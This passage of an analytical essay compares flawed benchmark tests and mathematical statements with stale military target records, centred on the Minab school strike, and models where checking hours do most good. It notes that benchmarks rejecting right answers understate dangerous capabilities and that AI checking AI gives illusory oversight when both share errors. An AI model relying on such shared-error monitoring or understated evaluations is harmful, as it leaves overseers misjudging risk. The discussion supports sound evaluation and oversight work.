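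More capable models helped with the second audit. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and read the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Five engineers also examined each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken. The agents found most of what the engineers found but were more lenient. Neither group studied the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

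### Why a bad statement is easier to correct than a bad target

Mathematicians and programmers have three advantages over targeting staff. The first is that outsiders can read the specification. News about problem 124 reached the Lean forum at 8:53 one morning, and Bloom posted an explanation of the two versions shortly after noon. Nobody in Minab could have looked up the database entry that listed the school as part of a naval base.

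Mathematicians can retract a mistake. OpenAI retracted three of its 722 papers over a sign error, and the proof of the wrong version of problem 728 did no harm while people waited for the right one. Mathematicians also have time to check. Erdős's wording went unexamined for 28 years without hurting anyone, and the Yang–Mills committee could spend a month on definitions. By contrast, the staff at Bagram had one minute to notice that the coordinates of the Kunduz hospital were on their no-strike list.

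It also helps that mathematical definitions, unlike records of buildings, do not go out of date.

Even with these advantages, SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI abandoned it, and its recommended replacement was no better. Some consequences of a bad benchmark are also irreversible. OpenAI uses scores from such benchmarks to track dangerous capabilities and decide how to release its models. Tests that reject right answers make a model look less capable than it is, so a company that relied on them might release the model with too few precautions.

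## Where to put the checking

Mathematicians could spend a month on the definitions behind one proof because waiting did no harm. Targeting staff have far more records than they have time to check, so they have to decide which ones to check, how, and when.

Analysts can't check every satellite image. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an executive at the satellite company Maxar said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. A target list is much smaller and takes far less time to check. At half an hour per site, one person could check 1,000 sites in 500 hours, or about three months of work.

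### Five places to check

Staff can catch a wrong record when they enter it, when they maintain old entries, or by rechecking the site just before they act. Failing that, someone can stop the action while it is under way or review it afterwards.

| Where | Errors it can catch | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of records | Sites that have changed since the entry | Steady work, mostly on records nobody will use | Managers cut it, or staff renew entries without looking |
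| Entry of a new record | Guesses, bad methods, wrong labels | Minutes per record | Nobody can foresee later changes |
| Independent look just before acting | Old and new errors alike | Delay, and a lot of work at once | The reviewer reads the same file or has no time |
| Power to stop | Whatever comes to light at the last moment | Some lost targets | The person with doubts lacks proof, authority or time |
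| Review afterwards | Other errors with the same cause | Investigators' time, and embarrassment | Secrecy, or a wrong building that looks like a success |

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups the Minab strike with those in Kunduz and Kabul as preventable. That seems right, but they were preventable at different points. In Minab, better upkeep of the records would have corrected the entry for the school. At Kunduz the records were correct, and someone at Bagram needed to compare the coordinates with the no-strike list and stop the attack. In Kabul there was no earlier record of the driver to maintain, so the best chance of preventing the strike was a review by someone who had not spent the day following the car.

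Keeping every target record up to date takes more work per strike than checking records just before a strike, because most targets on a list are never attacked. If a military eventually strikes one target in ten, nine tenths of the upkeep goes to targets it never strikes. A check just before the strike covers only the targets about to be struck, but the work must be done all at once. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran. At half an hour each, checking that many would have taken 21 analysts two days of twelve-hour shifts.

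That is a small team for a war on this scale. The half hour is an assumption, though, and would only be enough to compare old and new images, not to repeat the agencies' full vetting. Still, the reviewers lacked that comparison, and Albergotti points out that without it, people with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

The best time to ask how someone found a location is when they enter it, because they still remember. The analyst who placed the Yugoslav procurement directorate could have described the method in two sentences. A check at entry would not have helped in Minab, where the entry was originally correct.

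The power to stop adds almost no burden until someone uses it, but it depends on new information arriving in time. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the school compound in Minab. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and telephoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. It is not publicly known whether anyone checked the damage from the first strike before the other missiles arrived. There may have been no chance to do so if the ships fired all three together, but if they fired them separately, a picture of the damage might have shown that the building was a school.

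A review comes too late for the first victims, but it can protect others if the same mistake has affected many records. Suppose 20 records are wrong, 15 of them because a military site changed use after the record was made. If staff understand one of those 15 mistakes on the second day of a war, they know what to look for in the other 14. In the Minab case, people in the Pentagon seem to have understood the mistake quickly. According to 凤凰网, officials involved in the internal inquiry said that some staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The New Arab reported that a source told CNN officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, and that "It was obviously old info".

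The formal findings took much longer. An American official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the delay after April came about because the failures went back years, involved several layers and needed further examination. That is a fair reason to delay a final report, but not to delay rechecking other old entries, which staff could have begun as soon as they suspected the cause.

### Where to spend the next hour

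A simple rule helps to choose between these checks. An hour of checking is worth

*n* × *p* × *d* × *h*,

where *n* is the number of records someone can check in that hour and *p* is the chance that a record contains an error nobody has caught. The chance that this particular check would find the error is *d*, and *h* is the harm that finding it would avert. The next hour should go wherever the product is largest.

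Suppose a command has 1,000 records, 20 of them stale, and 100 hours for checking. It could spend six minutes on each record, comparing the folder with the database. This would catch a mistyped coordinate but none of the stale entries, because the folder and the database contain the same outdated facts. The reviews of the Belgrade target had the same problem of circular validation.

The command could instead spend thirty minutes per record comparing the entry with fresh satellite images, but it could then check only 200 records. Suppose this check catches 80% of stale entries, and that the 200 oldest records contain 16 of the 20.

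| Use of the 100 hours | Records checked | Stale entries among them | Stale entries found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread every folder | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Compare images for 200 random records | 200 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Compare images for the 200 oldest | 200 | 16 | 12.8 |

Rereading every folder is worthless here because *d* is zero, even though it looks the most thorough and would let a commander report that staff had reviewed the whole list. Starting with the oldest records finds four times as many errors as choosing at random, because *p* is 8% instead of 2%.

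The best place to check changes as the work proceeds. After the first 100 hours, about 3.2 stale entries remain among the old records, and comparing the same images again would probably miss them again. The other 800 records contain four stale entries, so an hour of image comparison there would find only 0.008 of them on average. If searching local websites also takes half an hour per record and catches half of what the images missed, using it on the old records would find about 0.017 errors an hour, roughly twice as many. Checking the riskiest records again with a different source can therefore find more errors per hour than starting on the rest.

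Errors also differ in the harm they do. A mistake might kill five people at a remote radar station and a hundred at a compound in a town. Even if the radar station's record has an 8% chance of being wrong and the compound's only 2%, the compound's should be checked first. Checking it averts 0.02 × 0.8 × 100 = 1.6 deaths on average, against 0.32 for the radar station. These figures assume that the military will strike both. If a strike is unlikely, *h* is smaller.

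By this rule, the Minab compound should have been near the top of the queue because its entry was old, it stood at the edge of residential streets, and it was on the list for the first day. Central Command's analysts began with launchers and aircraft instead.

One weakness of the rule is that nobody knows *p* in advance, but staff can estimate it by checking a random sample from each age group. They should also reserve a few hours for checking records that seem safe, because otherwise nobody will test the assumption that those records are accurate.

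Delay can also lead to deaths, sometimes more than checking would prevent. Suppose a missile launcher has a 5% chance of firing during a half-hour check, and would kill 20 people if it did. Waiting then leads to one death on average. If there is a 2% chance that the target is really a civilian vehicle among 50 people, and the check would catch 80% of such mistakes, it saves 0.8 lives on average. On these numbers the crew should fire at once. But if the target is a depot that will be no more dangerous tomorrow, as is true of most buildings, waiting adds almost no risk and the same check is clearly worthwhile.

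### Proposals for better records

The easiest reform is to record how someone found a location, as Hamre proposed in 1999. This adds a few minutes per record and lets later reviewers see which targets need a closer look. It works only if reviewers understand the method and agree on what words like "probable" mean. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) found that the Joint Staff had spread common terms for confidence through its manuals but had not defined how certain a commander must be before striking. The Joint Staff replied that its task had been only to standardise the terms. The inspector general had also issued a classified advisory, *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, which its website listed on 17 February 2026, eleven days before the Minab strike.

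Another proposal is for records to expire unless someone renews them. Suppose 1% of sites change use each year, a renewal takes half an hour, and renewal always catches a change.

| Records expire after | Hours of renewal a year for 1,000 records | Stale records at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50 | About 50 |
| 5 years | 100 | About 25 |
| 2 years | 250 | About 10 |

Shorter limits bring diminishing returns. Going from ten years to five removes 25 stale records for 50 extra hours a year, while going from five to two removes another 15 for another 150 hours a year. Short limits make sense for sites in towns, and long ones for sites in the desert.

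Expiry has an advantage over a warning because it removes a target from the list if nobody acts, whereas a warning leaves it there. The 2016 standards already contain a rule of this kind, but staff can satisfy it without learning anything new. US Senator Kaine (2026) complained to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". A renewal should therefore require evidence newer than the last renewal, such as a recent image of each building in a compound.

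Under pressure, commanders will want to override expiry dates, as CNN's sources said they did with the warnings about Iranian data. Software cannot prevent this, and perhaps it should not, since some unchecked targets are urgent. But it can require an officer to enter a name and a reason for each override, and send a copy to someone outside the chain of command. At a minute each, 600 overrides would take ten hours. Officers might soon paste in the same sentence every time, but investigators would at least know who had seen each warning, which remains unclear in the Minab case.

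Staff could also list protected places as carefully as targets. The Belgrade databases failed partly because nobody had this job. An accurate list helps only if its compilers use different sources from the people who choose targets. If they do, and the list includes 90% of schools, comparing it with the target list exposes nine in ten of the schools that have become targets. Listing every school, clinic and mosque in a country the size of Iran would take enormous work. Analysts could start with the protected places within a few hundred metres of each target already on file, but newly found targets would still need the wider list.

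Much of that information is public. The Decoder reports a proposal for software that compares target records with services such as Google Maps and flags disagreements for a person to examine. It might well have worked in Minab, where maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, according to ProPublica. Reuters also found the school's website. But anyone can add a false label to a public map, so an army could protect a barracks by labeling it a clinic. A person should therefore look more closely at a flagged target before deciding whether to remove it from the list.

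Such software helps most when time is short. In the earlier example, suppose it flags 60% of stale records and 10% of sound ones. Among the 200 oldest records, it flags 28, including 9.6 of the 16 stale ones. Analysts need 14 hours to compare images for those 28 and find about 7.7 errors. If they spent the same 14 hours on old records chosen at random, they would find about 1.8. With the full 100 hours, the software doesn't help them find more errors in the old records, because they can check all 200 without it.

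### The legal duty to verify

Checking targets is also a legal obligation. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, the people who plan or approve an attack must take every feasible step to confirm that its targets are neither civilians nor civilian property. They must also take constant care to spare civilians during an operation. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Just Security and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* both treat the duty to verify as customary law that binds it anyway. Human Rights Watch adds that forces must cancel or suspend an attack once it is apparent that the target is not military.

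According to Just Security, the Defense Intelligence Agency's label did not relieve anyone at Central Command of the responsibility to verify the data, which targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander who approved the strike all shared. Shared responsibility is hard to enforce. Two weeks after the strike, people briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that they still did not know who had failed to verify the data. An organisation can reduce this problem by naming one person who must verify each target, though the others remain legally responsible.

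Most of the disagreement is about the word "feasible". Just Security accepts that what is feasible depends on the time, resources and conditions of an operation, but argues that target data must at least be reasonably current. It finds the strike hard to reconcile with the duty because the site was fixed and unclassified satellite images showed the change. Human Rights Watch says the United States "clearly did not" take all feasible precautions.

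In the command's defence, its analysts had only days to update thousands of records, and they worked on the most dangerous targets first. This defence is partly persuasive if feasibility means what those analysts could have done in those days, but much weaker if it means what the United States could have done, because the country had years to correct the entry and chose when the war began. Leaving an unchecked building off the first day's list was also feasible, and would have taken none of the analysts' time.

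If a government with fewer analysts has a lighter duty to check, it could reduce that duty by dismissing the people who do the checking. A sensible reading of "feasible" therefore has to include reasonable preparation before a war, though this makes it harder to say how much is enough.

According to Just Security, international law requires that a target actually be a military objective, while the United States holds that a reasonable belief in good faith is enough. The difference matters most in a case like Kabul, where analysts sincerely misread what they saw. In the Minab case, both standards raise much the same question of whether it was reasonable to rely on an entry about ten years out of date.

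A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a war crime. Just Security says a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, is unlikely to succeed because it would require proof of intent. It says that holding a commander responsible for subordinates' acts would probably require evidence of a specific warning about the building, but the warnings CNN described were about Iranian data in general. A more realistic charge would be dereliction of duty under American military law, which covers negligence but requires prosecutors to identify whose duty it was. Human Rights Watch, however, counts reckless violations as possible war crimes, and a UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

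### The cuts to civilian protection

The Pentagon had been building an organisation for some of this work. In August 2022, after the Kabul strike, it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, with 133 actions under 11 objectives. ProPublica reports that it assigned about 200 people, some to regional commands and some to a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Their jobs included mapping where civilians lived and worked, and checking and updating the no-strike list.

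The DoD OIG found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed more than half of the 11 objectives. That month the Army secretary and the acting head of Pentagon policy each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the center. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but commands reassigned their staff, the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm, and the committee in charge stopped meeting. By the deadline at the end of September 2025, the Pentagon had not fully completed any of the objectives.

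The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* reports that the center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff could not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although ProPublica reports that it refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign.

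The cuts affected several of the five places to check. Fewer people were available to maintain the no-strike list. The Army also ended its training for *red teams*, groups that look for flaws in a plan from outside the team that made it. The 2022 plan included using red teams to guard against mistaken identification. The Joint Staff blamed a lack of funds and said it was exploring other training with the University at Albany.

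The loss of the database weakened review afterwards, but perhaps less than it seems, because DoD OIG says users who tested it found it unusable. Central Command still needed a working tool of that kind. Its commander, Admiral Cooper, told senators in May that Minab was the only case of civilian casualties he knew of after more than 13,600 American strikes, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger*. Cooper said there was "no way we can corroborate that" when asked about reports of strikes on 22 schools and several hospitals. Airwars had recorded more than 300 incidents of civilian harm in Iran.

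Officials on the Joint Staff and at the commands told the Pentagon's inspector general that the cuts raised the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. They also warned that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from other work, so checking has a military benefit as well as a humanitarian one. The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires, and asked for a plan to ensure it did.

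Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, refused, replying that the department already met the law's requirements because it had appointed a responsible official and the center still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the law also requires the official to oversee compliance with the policy and assigns the center specific tasks. This is the better reading of the duties the report quotes, because a center that stays open with too few people to do its work does not meet them. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Representative Adam Smith went further and told the Army's leadership that it was "in violation of the law right now".

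Wes Bryant led the center's assessments of civilian harm until he lost his job in the cuts, which he has campaigned against since. He told The Intercept that the inspector general's report was a "whitewash" because it did not say that leaders had targeted the whole program for closure. Just Security mentions concerns about the political independence of the inspector general's office, but finds that many of the report's results match earlier research by a civilian-protection group.

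It is uncertain whether the full program would have saved the school. Former staff told ProPublica that they would have begun mapping civilian sites and updating the no-strike list months before the war. Ten people at Central Command, working 50 hours each, could have spent half an hour on each of 1,000 targets, so the team was large enough for a basic check. But even before the cuts, fourteen Pentagon organisations struggled to hire and train qualified people, and the committee did not decide who was responsible for each action until December 2024. At most, the evidence shows that the cuts removed people whose job was to find the error and who probably had time to do it.

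Critics of the program told the Pentagon that the laws of war and existing procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to act quickly. The first argument is hard to defend after Minab, where the existing procedures failed to keep a school from being targeted. The concern about slowing commanders down is reasonable for urgent targets, but it does not apply to updating a target list months before a war.

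### Scarce checkers and shared data

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect the shortage of checkers to spread well beyond the military. They argue that as AI makes tasks cheap to carry out, people's capacity to verify the results will become the scarce resource. In their model, automating a task is safe only if a machine can do it for less than a person's wage and someone can verify the result within the available budget. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing the task, but human time and experience limit how far the cost of verifying it can fall.

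They write the cost of verification as

*c* = *w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is the checker's experience and *t* is how long it takes to learn whether a result was right. Suppose one expert has twice the experience of another but earns three times as much. Each check by the more experienced expert then costs 1.5 times as much. Slow feedback also raises the cost, and feedback on air strikes can be very slow. The Pentagon took more than three and a half years to acknowledge the civilian deaths in the 2017 strike in Mosul.

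Catalini and colleagues conclude that organisations will have to check samples instead of everything, so a rule for allocating checking hours matters more. They also predict that organisations will check too little when others bear the harm. An organisation that pays for only a tenth of the damage its mistakes cause will stop paying for checks once an hour of checking prevents less than ten times its cost in damage. Catalini and colleagues recommend stricter liability and mandatory insurance for companies. A military at war faces little of either, so investigations and public pressure have to provide more of the incentive to check.

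The paper presents a theoretical model rather than measurements, and it fits some parts of the Minab case better than others. Analysts were scarce in the days before the war, but the problem in 2019 was an unconnected database. Catalini and colleagues also describe tasks that are much easier to verify than to do. If someone thinks to check whether a building is a school, finding out is often easy too.

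They also warn that using AI to do work may eliminate the junior jobs in which people learn to check that work. A similar loss of jobs could worsen the shortage of targeting experts that Shanahan described, though it did not cause that shortage.

Letting AI do the checking can save time, but it may not catch errors in the data the AI is given. According to The Intercept, an AI assistant used in an Army exercise cut the time needed to produce assessments of the civilian environment by 97%, but the account gives no measure of their accuracy. If the assistant's data leave out a school, its assessment will leave it out too.

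Catalini and colleagues call AI verification of AI an illusion when both systems fail in the same ways, because there appears to be more checking but the errors remain. Minab may be an example. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. If this secondhand account is correct, Maven was passing on the false entry that some staff expected it to flag. People would then have been showing automation bias by relying on the lack of a warning from Maven about a record that Maven itself had used, with no second source to correct the error.

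Automated checks are still worth having if they compare the target database with other evidence, such as new images and public websites. Rereading the database alone provides no independent evidence that an entry is wrong. Before relying on a checking program, staff could plant 50 false entries in a copy of the database and count how many the program flags. If it flags 40, they have a rough estimate of *d* for errors like those. The planted errors should include some that are hard to spot, such as one building that has changed use inside a compound that otherwise has not.
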